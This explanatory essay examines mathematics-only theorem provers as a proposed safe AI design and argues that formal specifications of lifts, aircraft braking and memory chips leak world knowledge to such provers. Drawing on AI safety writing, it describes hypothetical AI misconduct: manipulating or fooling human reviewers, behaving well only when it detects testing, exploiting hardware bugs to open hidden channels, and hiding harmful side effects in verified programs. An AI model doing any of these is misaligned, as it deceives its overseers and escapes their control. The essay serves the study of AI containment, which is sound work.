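# What formal specifications reveal about the world to AI systems that only prove theorems

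## Mathematics-only provers and the reasons for keeping them ignorant

A mathematics-only prover is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Its developers would give it only mathematics, both in training and in use, and withhold everything about the physical and social world. Researchers who worry about losing control of very capable AI systems have discussed the idea since the 2010s, because such a system could far surpass people at something valuable and still be fairly safe to run. A plan to deceive people or break out of a computer depends on facts about people and computers, so a system without those facts would have little to base one on.

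Much of what people would want from a superhuman prover lies outside mathematics, such as software without security holes, processors without design faults, and cars that brake in time. To get a prover's help with these, someone has to describe in a logical language what the system must do and what its surroundings are like. Such descriptions contain world knowledge, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, such as how memory chips leak charge or how fast drivers react. People have had several reasons for wanting a prover to know only mathematics, and how much this world knowledge weakens the case for such a prover depends on the reason.

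### Proofs, checkers and specifications

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a logical language. Each statement either is an axiom, accepted without proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The last statement is the theorem. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a small program, called a proof checker, can go through the list line by line and accept it only if every step follows the rules. A statement is provable if a proof of it exists, even if no one has found one; *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic course, defines "x is provable" as "there is some y such that y is a proof of x".

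Take a program that reads a number n, starts a running total at zero, adds 1, then 2, then 3 and so on up to n, and prints the total. Given 4, it prints 10. A formal specification is a statement in a logical language of what a system must do and what its designers may assume about its surroundings. For the adding program it could read:

*If the input n is a whole number and not negative, then the program stops, and its output s satisfies 2s = n(n + 1).*

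The part that begins with "if" is the assumption, and the theorem would be false without it. When n is −3, the program adds nothing and prints 0, but n(n + 1) is 6.

The proof uses induction on the number of rounds to show that 2t(k) = k(k + 1), where t(k) is the running total after k rounds. Before the first round both sides are 0. If the claim holds after k rounds, the next round adds k + 1, so 2t(k + 1) = k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2), which is the same claim for k + 1. The program stops after n rounds, so 2s = n(n + 1). In a fully formal version, each step breaks up into many smaller ones, down to the rules for multiplying out brackets, and the checker requires all of them.

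A prover is a system that searches for such proofs. Searching is harder than checking, because a checker reads one proof once, while a prover has to find a valid proof among an unlimited number of invalid ones. For a difficult theorem, that may take ideas nobody has had before. This difference first draws people concerned with safety to theorem proving, because they can use a proof from a source they do not trust at all and need to trust only the checker and their own reading of the theorem.

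The theorem about the adding program is pure mathematics. It refers to whole numbers and a rule for combining them, but not to any computer that might run the rule.

### From the provability oracle to STEM AI

The most restricted design comes from *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.) Yudkowsky develops the design through a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps looking for ways it could still do harm. Each time, Alice limits the system a little more.

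Alice first puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending answers home. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on how electrons flow through the transistors, which a clever enough program might learn to exploit. Alice wraps the AI in three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she doesn't tell it about people either. But it might deduce a lot from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits and fixes the moment at which it arrives, so that the AI cannot use timing to send a message. But Bob has no reason to trust even a few bits of its advice about which policy to follow. In the last version, the AI writes proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A checker reads the proofs, outputs 0 or 1, and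 is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this system might work but doubts that it would be of much use.

In this design, nobody reads the proof, and the outside world gets only a single bit. A 1 means that a proof exists, whatever the AI wanted, but a 0 means only that the AI did not deliver one. That could be because no proof exists, because the search failed, or because the AI withheld the proof.

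Yudkowsky returned to provers in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He imagined a case in which a machine-readable proof of one theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, would immediately save the world, for example because aliens would trade a safe superintelligence for it. One plausible approach then would be to build a "shallow mind", though he was not sure that it would work. This mind would play against itself, memorise an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns in proofs, and use its broad memory and deep search to make up for never grasping mathematics as abstractly as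 people do.

The learned patterns would need an outer framework to direct the search. Yudkowsky compared this framework to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by combining a trained sense of promising moves with an explicit search. He thought such a framework might be powerful enough without reasoning about itself, and that a superhuman but non-agentic prover would plausibly be much easier to build than other superhuman systems. Ngo imagined a machine that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. Its developers might train it by pitting a program that sets problems against one that solves them. Both men considered a prover a comparatively hopeful case for safety, Yudkowsky because its thinking could be shallow and Ngo because its understanding could be limited to mathematics.

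Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about how sharply mathematics differs from modelling the real world. Yudkowsky thought an AI that only studies observations it had no hand in producing would be more dangerous than one that only does mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than a scientist that plans its own experiments. Pure mathematics "not describing Earthly objects" seemed to him to lack an important structural feature of the scientific problem, because it gives the system no real world to model. Ngo thought modelling the world was a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics problems to people moving about in physical bodies. A specification of a real device falls somewhere in that range. The later post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects Yudkowsky's remarks and proposes using mathematical AIs in finance, materials science, nuclear energy and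 code-breaking, provided people can define the tasks formally.

The broadest version of the proposal excludes knowledge of people rather than of the world at large. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls it STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields. They also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internals to find out what it is computing, to make sure that its computation concerns only its "sandbox", the closed world of those problems. The aim is a powerful problem-solver with no human model, or internal representation of how people think, judge or behave. Hubinger mentions theorem proving and protein folding as STEM problems on which machine learning had already made progress. A STEM AI may therefore learn a great deal of chemistry and physics,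 unlike a mathematics-only prover.

Hubinger does not expect the training objective to make the system safe. He thinks the best possible solvers of STEM problems would probably be malign, since they would have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people. Safety therefore depends on which system training actually produces. Leaving out human models may help here too, because a network that models an agent, such as a human, is more likely to become agent-like itself. The sandbox is also not enough on its own, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still create another model that considers what is outside. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the network from running any goal-directed search of its own or ensure that every such search is myopic. A myopic system chooses its output by a fixed standard, without considering the output's later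 effects. For a prover, the standard could be whether the checker accepts the proof.

### Four reasons for ignorance

These designs withhold different things from the system, and their authors had different dangers in view. Four reasons recur, and the numbers will serve to tell them apart:

1. A system without human models is worse at manipulating people.
2. When people judge the outputs of a system without human models, their judgement is a more independent audit.
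3. A system that knows nothing of its own situation cannot reason about whether its developers are training it, testing it or relying on it.
4. A system that knows nothing of physical computers cannot reason about the machine it runs on.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case for the first two. It first separates what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as giving approval or going by what looks good in the time available. Human models are models of these procedures, for example a network that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

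They imagine a team that has built a highly capable AI and wants it to design a new city's mass transit system. The team is not sure that it has solved the safety problems but is confident enough to try. It runs the AI in a sandbox on fake data about a city, and then on more outlandish fake data to see whether the results hold up. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. They ask whether the team should now give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

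Kumar and Garrabrant think much depends on whether the AI contains a human model. If it does not, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably looks good because it is good, since the system had nothing else to optimise for. If it does, the design will be suited partly to moving passengers and partly to winning approval, and where these goals conflict the team has to worry that the design favours approval. The error runs towards approval because the reviewers have only human judgement to go by, with no separate way to measure whether the city will get what it wants.

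The argument is at bottom one about conditional probability. The team wants to know P(good | looks good), which by Bayes' rule equals

P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good).

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and nine in ten of the good ones look good to reviewers. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, perhaps two in ten of its bad designs also look good, and a favourable review raises the probability that a design is good from 50% to about 82%. If the system has learned what reviewers like, nine in ten of its bad designs might also look good. A favourable review then leaves the probability at 50%, so it gives no evidence that the design is good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

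Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. A human model inside the system increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, and an audit is useful only to the extent that it is independent. They compare a system with a human model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. Had the student studied the material, the score would reflect knowledge of it, but instead it reflects skill at passing the test, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about anything else.

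Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If a team repeatedly rejects a flawed design, debugs the system and tries again, it will tend to end up with a system whose flaws the team fails to notice. But this selection acts only once per round of auditing. Optimisation inside a system with a human model acts far more often, so they expect the bias toward fooling the auditors to be much stronger in such a system.

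Even when a checker verifies a prover's proofs, a person still decides whether the theorem is worth relying on. If the prover outputs a program or circuit along with its proof, someone will probably inspect the program or circuit too. Reason 2 concerns these human judgements.

Kumar and Garrabrant begin their argument about manipulation with ordinary software bugs. People with a correct theory of safe AI may still implement it wrongly, so they should want designs close to the intended one to be safe too. A faulty system might break into computers that its owners believe secure, hide its activity, or manipulate the people around it. A good psychological model makes each of these easier, because the system can use it to infer what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to different behaviours. A system that models people accurately is also already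 close to one that uses the model against them, and a small fault could turn the first into the second. A system without the model would have to acquire it first. In their cruder example, a bug reverses the sign of the objective, so the system pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. The outcome is likely to be less terrible if the objective was about solving puzzles than if it was about human preferences.

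An older form of this idea is the "behaviorist genie" described on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. This is an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but can model minds only with approved models. The name alludes to the behaviourist psychologists, who declined to discuss their subjects' inner lives. The restriction is meant to ease problems such as the AI deceiving or manipulating its programmers.

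Kumar and Garrabrant add two lesser concerns, that detailed models of people might suffer and that they might produce unplanned agents within the system. They give theorem proving as an example of a human-independent task, but note that even tasks that seem independent reveal a little about the people who set them.

The case for reasons 3 and 4 is more scattered. The ability that reason 3 would deny the system is called "situational awareness". *Situational Awareness*, a reference page on the term, quotes the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as a cluster of skills: making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped one and still do, knowing one's position relative to those with power over one, and understanding how one's actions affect them.

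A prover's ignorance of the world matters for safety because of testing, the subject of Cotra's talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. Developers test a system to predict how it will behave once people depend on it. The prediction fails if the system can tell testing from deployment and has some reason to behave well only during testing. A system with no concept of tests, developers or deployment cannot use reasoning to behave differently in the two situations. During the talk, an audience member compared the desired condition to a placebo, since a patient who cannot tell which pill is real cannot change their behaviour accordingly. A mathematics-only prover would know even less than the patient, because it would have no concept of a trial.

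In the 2021 conversation, Ngo came closest to discussing provers when he found it plausible that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, meaning it would not know that it is an AI or that it is in training. He believed fairly strongly that a system would not develop a model of itself by accident, without considerable pressure from its training to do so. Yudkowsky did not share that confidence.

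Reason 4 appears in Yudkowsky's dialogue, where Alice tells the AI nothing about its hardware. She explains that the AI could then hardly work out how anything it controls relates to the radio waves leaving the chamber. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a later post about theorem-proving oracles, describes the kind of hardware attack at issue. An AI permitted to answer only yes or no might realise that running particular instructions on particular processors at particular times can trigger a hardware bug and change another program's memory on the same machine. It could then do far more than answer yes or no. The post treats this as an engineering problem to be solved with better languages and hardware. Ignorance is a further obstacle, because an attack that depends on the quirks of one processor is hard to plan for an AI that knows nothing about processors.

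*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) gives the most general argument for reasons 3 and 4 together. It proposes an AI that learns to predict all the data on the internet but has no concept of "me". If this system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from news stories that an AI project uses a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that project. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes divides the danger into two ingredients. The first is self-knowledge, such as a record in the system's model of the world that it has just written a 0 into a certain register. The second is knowledge of what follows from that, for instance that programmers will see the register and change their behaviour. A system with both can learn how its decisions affect the world and can begin to choose them for their effects. Byrnes thought deception and self-preservation would be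 out of the question for a system that did not know it was a calculation taking place in a physical universe.

Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming and soon replaced it with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, where he later added a note saying he was no longer excited about the direction. The division into two ingredients is still useful. His oracle was meant to know nearly everything about the world and nothing about itself. A mathematics-only prover would lack the second ingredient entirely, because it would have no concept of programmers or registers, and it would have no obvious source for the first.

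A mathematics-only prover would be ignorant in a different way from the systems that Yudkowsky (2015) considers in *Epistemic exclusion*. An epistemic exclusion is a gap in the knowledge of a system that otherwise models the world freely, as when an AI predicts everything except the contents of someone's basement. Such a gap is hard to maintain because the missing fact can often be inferred from others. Yudkowsky asks how one would build an excellent mathematician that never knows whether 333 is a prime number, and what it would do if asked to multiply 3 by 111. Proponents of a mathematics-only prover want never to give it knowledge of the rest of the world, rather than to exclude one part of that knowledge. Most present-day provers do not meet this condition, because they are built from models trained on large amounts of human text.

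### Ignorance, narrow channels and checked outputs

The provability oracle combines three safeguards: the AI knows little, only one bit gets out, and a checker verifies that bit. It is easy to credit the AI's ignorance with protection that comes from the one-bit channel or the checker, so it helps to look at designs that have only one of the three.

Restricting an AI's outputs does not limit what it knows. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Such an AI could know any amount of psychology and computer engineering. STEM AI, by contrast, lacks models of humans, but its answers can be as long as a full design for a molecule or a machine.

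*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* gives the clearest example of how tight a channel can get. The AI receives a statement and tries to prove or refute it. A checker discards anything invalid, and people learn only whether the statement is true, the statement is false, or the AI gave up. As long as the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a valid proof and a valid refutation, so for any statement the AI can settle, it can only give the correct answer or give up. The people in charge shut it down if it gives up on more than 1% of questions, which leaves very little room for sending signals by choosing when to give up. These limits don't depend on what the AI knows, but they do assume that it has no other channel. An AI could open one by exploiting a hardware bug, which is the subject of Reason 4.

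Checking the output gives a different kind of guarantee. If the checker works, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the prover is a liar with a complete model of its readers. But the guarantee covers only the theorem. The same post gives the example of asking an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI could return a program that sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war, and the proof could still be flawless because the specification didn't rule that out. Many programs satisfy any given specification, and the checker accepts any of them that comes with a valid proof.

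Keeping a prover ignorant protects against harms that the checker cannot prevent. To pick out the one sorting program in a vast number that would start a war, a prover needs to know that weapons exist, that computers control them, and how a sorting program could reach those computers. A prover without this knowledge might still return a program with a harmful side effect, but only by accident, and a reviewer can catch an accident much more easily than a program designed to get past review.

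## The argument that a specification tells the prover about the world

Developers who want to keep a prover ignorant of the world need to check what their requests reveal. A request for a sorting program reveals very little, because sorting is pure mathematics. A request about an actual computer reveals more, even if the program only adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The theorem about that program gives a total of 5,000,050,000 for n = 100,000. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which cannot represent anything above 4,294,967,295. On such a machine the running total starts again from zero when it passes that limit, and the program prints 705,082,704. A true theorem about that machine therefore needs an assumption about how large its numbers can get, which gives the prover a fact about computers.

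### Four premises

The same thing happens with brakes, processors and encryption, which suggests a general argument against relying on a prover's ignorance. It has four premises:

- P1. To help with safety outside mathematics, a theorem must concern a real system or something people want.
- P2. Such a theorem needs a specification that describes the system, its surroundings or what people want.
- P3. A prover that receives this description gains world knowledge from it.
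- P4. That knowledge weakens the reasons for keeping the prover ignorant.

If the premises hold, each use that makes the prover valuable for safety also removes some of the ignorance that made it safe to run. How much it removes varies, since a limit on the size of numbers reveals much less than a full description of a hospital. How much the loss matters also depends on which of the four reasons for keeping the prover ignorant someone has in mind. Knowing the size of a computer's numbers might help a prover reason about the machine it runs on, but would hardly help it manipulate anyone.

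### Tasks that carry information

The observation behind P3 goes back at least to Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). Drexler imagines a time when AI systems can improve other AI systems and nobody understands what is inside them. He proposes having one such system rewrite another to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. This should remove facts, because they take up space and a good learner can acquire them later. Infants are born without a vocabulary, and no amount of intelligence would let them guess one, since, as Drexler points out, it could be Chinese, English or Klingon. Chemistry can't be guessed either, because it depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. He presumes that what the smaller learner must keep belongs to the formal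 sciences, such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

A learner like that would be close to a mathematics-only prover. Drexler wants people to train specialists from it, controlling what knowledge they receive, and superhuman theorem provers are among his examples. He notes that in some domains the tasks will contain potentially significant information about "seemingly unrelated aspects of the external world". He gives no example of this, and he thinks developers could limit the problem by not letting a system carry information from one task to the next.

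His own sketch of an AI for engineering shows how hard it is to do without a task description. In it, a chatbot discusses the design with the users, and another component turns the result into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. The specialists that produce the designs never deal with the users, but the description they receive includes the physics of the task.

Kumar and Garrabrant raised a similar difficulty in 2019, when they were writing about their worry over human models. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes "implicit human models", the information about people that a task contains even when nobody put it there on purpose. One example is designing a mass transit system, a task that is hard even to state without modelling people to some extent, because people will use the system. Even a more abstract task, such as a puzzle, contains information about its designer,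 especially if the designer has tuned it to encode a problem that people care about. A formal specification of a braking system is a puzzle of this kind.

Kumar and Garrabrant also give some support to P1. They say it is not obvious how someone who had solved theorem proving would use it to bring about a better future. Someone would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people. People would have to do this themselves or use systems that also do not model people.

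These are brief remarks in works on other subjects, and neither estimates how much a task reveals. The evidence for P2 is much more developed because software engineers had to face the same question for practical reasons.

### What a proof about the world has to assume

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a framework for it in which requirements are entirely about the world outside the computer. Zave describes the environment as "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

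Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains why this is a problem. The customer for a lift wants the car to come to the right floor and stop there. The computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read the sensors in the shaft, so it has no direct access to the car's position. Jackson calls events and states that belong to both the computer and its surroundings "shared phenomena". The customer's requirements usually concern events and states that are not shared, and only facts about the lift connect them to the ones that are.

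Jackson's formula for the connection is

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, the condition people want to be true in the world. S describes what the machine must do at its interface, in terms of shared phenomena alone. E contains the domain assumptions, statements about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be logically derived from E and S. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions taken from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, calls domain assumptions "indicative", meaning that they describe how things are, and requirements and specifications "optative", meaning that they describe how people would like things to be. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), calls the relationship between E, S and R the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

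Jackson uses "specification" for S alone. To establish R, a prover needs a formal specification in the wider sense, which includes E.

The lift shows what E has to contain. Jackson gives these facts, among others:

- The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor being switched on in the upward direction.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
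- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The computer starts the motor, waits for the sensor at the requested floor to come on, and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car takes 8 inches to halt, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car needed 12 inches to halt, the same program would leave it 3.75 inches too high. The proof therefore depends on the 8-inch stopping distance, which is a fact about a particular motor and car.

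Jackson insists that the formula is an entailment, meaning that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An implication, "if E and S are true, then R is true", might itself be one more claim about lifts. Human engineers can rely on common knowledge without writing it down, but a formal proof cannot, so every fact it uses has to be in E. This hurts the case for ignorance, because E has to state facts about the world that engineers could leave out. The case is helped by the fact that the prover needs nothing beyond what is stated, so it can prove that the lift stops at the floor without knowing what a building is.

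Some of the assumptions concern people. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, divides E into properties that hold by natural law and assumptions that might fail. He uses the example of a car whose handbrake should come off when the driver wants to start. The computer can observe the engine speed but not what the driver wants, so the proof relies on three assumptions: drivers press the accelerator if and only if they want to start, the engine speeds up if and only if they press it, and the sensor registers the change. Van Lamsweerde points out that air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the handbrake might come off when the driver does not want to start. In this example, the specification gives the prover a small model of human behavior, a single statement about how drivers act on their intentions.

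*Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, gives wider support for P2. It found that checking whether requirements are right depends heavily on knowledge of the domain. But this finding concerns the people who write and check the requirements. The formula is better evidence about provers, because it shows which statements the proof has to use.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

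Jackson's best-known example is reverse thrust on an aircraft, which directs the force of the engines forwards to slow the plane after landing. In the air it would be catastrophic, so the software should permit it only when the plane is moving on the runway. The software cannot detect this directly, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels when they turn.

In simplified form, with ↔ for "if and only if", the pieces are:

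- R: reverse thrust is available ↔ the plane is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available ↔ wheel pulses are arriving.
- E1: wheel pulses are arriving ↔ the wheels are turning.
- E2: the wheels are turning ↔ the plane is moving on the runway.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when pulses are arriving. By E1, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels are turning, and by E2, the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. So reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. A proof checker would accept this proof.

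E2 is false on a sufficiently wet runway. A plane aquaplanes when its tyres cannot squeeze the water out from under them, a danger that the Flight Safety Foundation describes in its guidance on landing distances. The wheels may then not turn even though the plane is moving fast. If they don't, no pulses arrive and the software does not allow reverse thrust. S and E1 are both true, and the software has done what its designers specified, but R is false.

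Something like this seems to have happened at Warsaw in September 1993, when a plane landed in a thunderstorm. According to *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the braking system did not detect that the plane had landed, and the brakes did not work for nine seconds. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway, struck an earth bank and caught fire. Investigators found no errors in the braking software, which had worked as specified. Van Lamsweerde writes that the accident "might have resulted" from assumption E2.

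A mathematics-only prover could not have caught the mistake, because E2 was one of its premises and nothing in mathematics contradicts it. The engineers would have had to find the mistake themselves and replace E2 with something true. They might have added how fast a plane must be going to aquaplane, how deep the water must be, or how much weight rests on the wheels after touchdown. Each addition would make the theorem more reliable but also give the prover a better description of runways, so the goal of an accurate specification conflicts with the goal of keeping the prover ignorant.

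The example also shows a limit of P2. Besides the theorem that E and S together entail R, there is a separate theorem that the software satisfies S, which can be proved without mentioning runways. Jackson regards this as the purpose of S, which gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Developers could use this separation to withhold facts about runways from a prover. The prover would still learn something about hardware if S required the machine to respond within a certain time, since Jackson notes that whether it can do so depends on the speed of the computer.

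### Theorems that describe no real system

Jackson wrote in a 1995 book that a specification "cannot be completely abstract because its ultimate subject matter is concrete". Verhoeff (2003), who collected quotations from the book in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, inserted "[really?]" after this sentence and wondered about customers who are mathematicians. People who worry about AI might be such customers. Perhaps they most need a theorem about computational complexity, learning or agents in general, and such a theorem need not describe any real system. If so, P1 is false.

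A version of this objection came up in February 2022 in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*. One commenter called research on AI theorem proving harmful. Another replied that it gave them the most hope, because it might produce the mathematics needed to make AI safe before such a system became generally capable. A sceptic answered that the hard part was finding the right definitions and theorems, and that a proof assistant was no help with that. A defender of the idea wanted a machine that would also come up with conjectures and definitions, and compared it to hearing the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan talk in his sleep.

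The sceptic's point also matters for keeping the prover ignorant of the world. There are infinitely many possible definitions, and a prover that knows only mathematics cannot tell which of them would help people control AI. People must either sort through what it produces or steer it towards what they need, and steering it tells it something about those needs.

Still, some pure theorems are clearly useful. Suppose a team tests N candidate image classifiers on the same n examples and wants to know how far to trust the results. A standard theorem in learning theory covers this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every candidate differs from its error rate on the examples by at most

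√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 3.1 percentage points. The theorem is the same whether the classifiers classify tumours or traffic signs, so a prover could discover it without learning anything about either.

But the theorem assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the classifier will face later. If the team took all its photographs of traffic signs in summer, that assumption may be false in January, in which case the theorem doesn't support the 3.1 points. E2 has the same problem, except that here the team can check the assumption without including it in the prover's input.

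So the objection holds wherever people can connect the general theorem to their own system unaided, which includes many useful cases. For example, a proof that no fast algorithm exists for some problem could strengthen the case that an encryption method is secure, and engineers could use the result without describing any device to the prover. But that proof would not address a bug in a device's software that might leak the encryption key. To rule that out, someone needs a theorem about the software, which may run to millions of lines, and this is the kind of work for which people would want a superhuman prover in the first place. P1 therefore seems right about guarantees for particular systems, but it is too strong as a claim about everything that could help.

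Pure theorems also reveal more about the world than they appear to. If someone asks a prover under what conditions an agent would allow a less capable overseer to switch it off, the theorem contains no contingent facts, but it is a contingent fact that someone asked for it. Kumar and Garrabrant's remark about puzzles applies here. A prover that can consider where its problems come from might recognize this one as a fairly good description of its own situation, which it could not do with a theorem about wheel sensors.

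### Training, feedback and hardware

A prover can learn about the world without a specification. Drexler distinguishes the information a system starts with, the information it takes in as it learns, and the information it keeps from its tasks. For a prover, the most important source apart from its tasks is training data. Provers built from models trained on human text already had information about wheels and wet runways before anyone asked them about an aircraft. They would learn little from the aircraft specification except that someone is working on reverse thrust. P3 has real force only against a prover trained without human text of this kind. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. The equivalent for a prover would be training on program-generated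 problems.

Feedback gives the prover less information about the world than a specification does. A proof checker's verdicts depend only on the rules of logic, so a prover could receive billions of them without learning a contingent fact. Human verdicts can reveal such facts, but if reviewers accept or reject a thousand designs in turn, their answers carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of ordinary text. A specification can exceed that in its first two lines. However, those bits are all about what reviewers approve of, which is what developers would want to keep from the prover if they rely on independent audits.

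Finally, a prover runs on a physical machine. If it can measure how long its own steps take, or detect errors in its memory, it has evidence about that machine even when every problem it receives is pure mathematics. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the provability oracle, Alice tries to cut off this kind of evidence with layers of simulation.

Developers can try to close these routes without changing the prover's task. They can generate the training problems, let only the checker give feedback and isolate the hardware. The specification is harder to deal with because it is part of that task. If the engineers delete the statement that connects the wheels to the runway, the prover learns less about aircraft, but the requirement about reverse thrust no longer follows from what is left.

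## What specifications of hardware, protocols, environments and human requirements disclose

How much a prover learns depends on which facts its proofs need, because engineers cannot leave those facts out. Detailed specifications already exist for memory chips, operating systems, internet security and driving, all areas where people would want a superhuman prover's help.

A specification can inform its reader through its stated content and through incidental evidence. The stated content is what its sentences assert and everything that follows logically from them. Incidental evidence is what its choice of names, constants and structure reveals beyond that. For example, Jackson's description of a lift states that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off, and his use of inches is incidental evidence of when and where he worked. If someone converted the lengths to centimetres,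 every theorem about the lift would still hold but the text would no longer mention inches, although a stopping distance of 20.32 centimetres might still suggest that the original used them.

### Memory chips

Most computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, a kind of memory that stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to restore it at regular intervals, which engineers call refreshing. JEDEC's *DDR4 SDRAM* (2012), a standard from the microelectronics industry's standards body, sets the timetable for one widely used generation of these chips. Up to 85 °C, the computer must send a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds on average. The manufacturer Micron puts the same rule differently in a data sheet also titled *DDR4 SDRAM*, which calls for 8,192 refresh commands every 64 milliseconds:

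64 ms / 8,192 = 7.8125 µs.

Hot chips need refreshing more often. Between 85 and 95 °C, the 8,192 refresh commands must fit into 32 milliseconds. *Automotive DDR4 SDRAM*, a data sheet for car chips, gives 16 milliseconds above 95 °C and 8 milliseconds above 105 °C. The next generation, DDR5, has shorter times throughout. Micron's *DDR5 SDRAM Product Core Data Sheet* (2021) gives 32 milliseconds up to 85 °C, or one command every 3.9 microseconds.

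Suppose engineers want a prover to verify a memory controller, the circuit that sends these commands. If they only want to know that it keeps to the timetable, the specification can consist of the timetable. If they want to know that a program always reads back what it wrote, they have to add an assumption about the chip. In simplified form:

*If every row gets a refresh at least once in every 64 milliseconds, and the temperature stays at or below 85 °C, then reading a row returns the value last written to it.*

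A row here is a line of memory cells that the chip opens and refreshes together.

A chip that kept its data for a century without refreshing would also satisfy this assumption, so strictly read, it does not state that memory ever loses data. Its presence suggests that memory does, since engineers would hardly make a guarantee depend on refreshing if the memory did not need it. The prover would therefore have only incidental evidence of the main physical fact behind the standard, that stored charge leaks, and that evidence would not mention charge. JEDEC is more explicit in the English text, where it warns that data retention "cannot be guaranteed" if a controller changes the refresh rate incorrectly.

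Many specifications state the conditions under which things go right but not what happens otherwise, because a proof rarely needs that description. A reader who only draws logical consequences can learn when a memory is reliable, for example, but learning how it fails requires asking why someone wrote the condition down.

Other constants in the standard support the same conclusion. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip needs at least 350 nanoseconds for each refresh and can do nothing else during it, so refreshing takes up about 4.5% of its time (350 of every 7,800 nanoseconds). Designers would not accept that loss without a good reason. The shorter refresh intervals for hot chips suggest that heat speeds up whatever refreshing is meant to prevent, and JEDEC also lets a chip skip some refresh commands below 45 °C.

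These constants are limits rather than measurements. A manufacturer guarantees that every cell will hold its data for at least 64 milliseconds, but most cells may hold it for much longer. A prover given only this guarantee could not determine how long any particular cell would last, so it would have less information about the chip than an engineer who had tested one.

In April 2024 JEDEC announced a further safeguard for DDR5, in which the memory chip counts how often the computer activates each row. If the count gets too high, the chip alerts the system, which pauses traffic to allow time to deal with the problem. The counter exists because very heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in the rows next to it. MITRE, a non-profit that does security research for the US government, lists the counter as a security measure, so it is also a hint that somebody might cause the disturbance on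 purpose.

A specification of the counter alone needs only a count, a limit and a signal. But a proof that data survive heavy use needs another assumption, for example that a row keeps its value as long as no neighbouring row has had more than N activations since the last refresh. To use this assumption, the prover has to know which rows are neighbours, which is a fact about the chip's physical layout. The assumption also strongly suggests that neighbouring rows affect each other.

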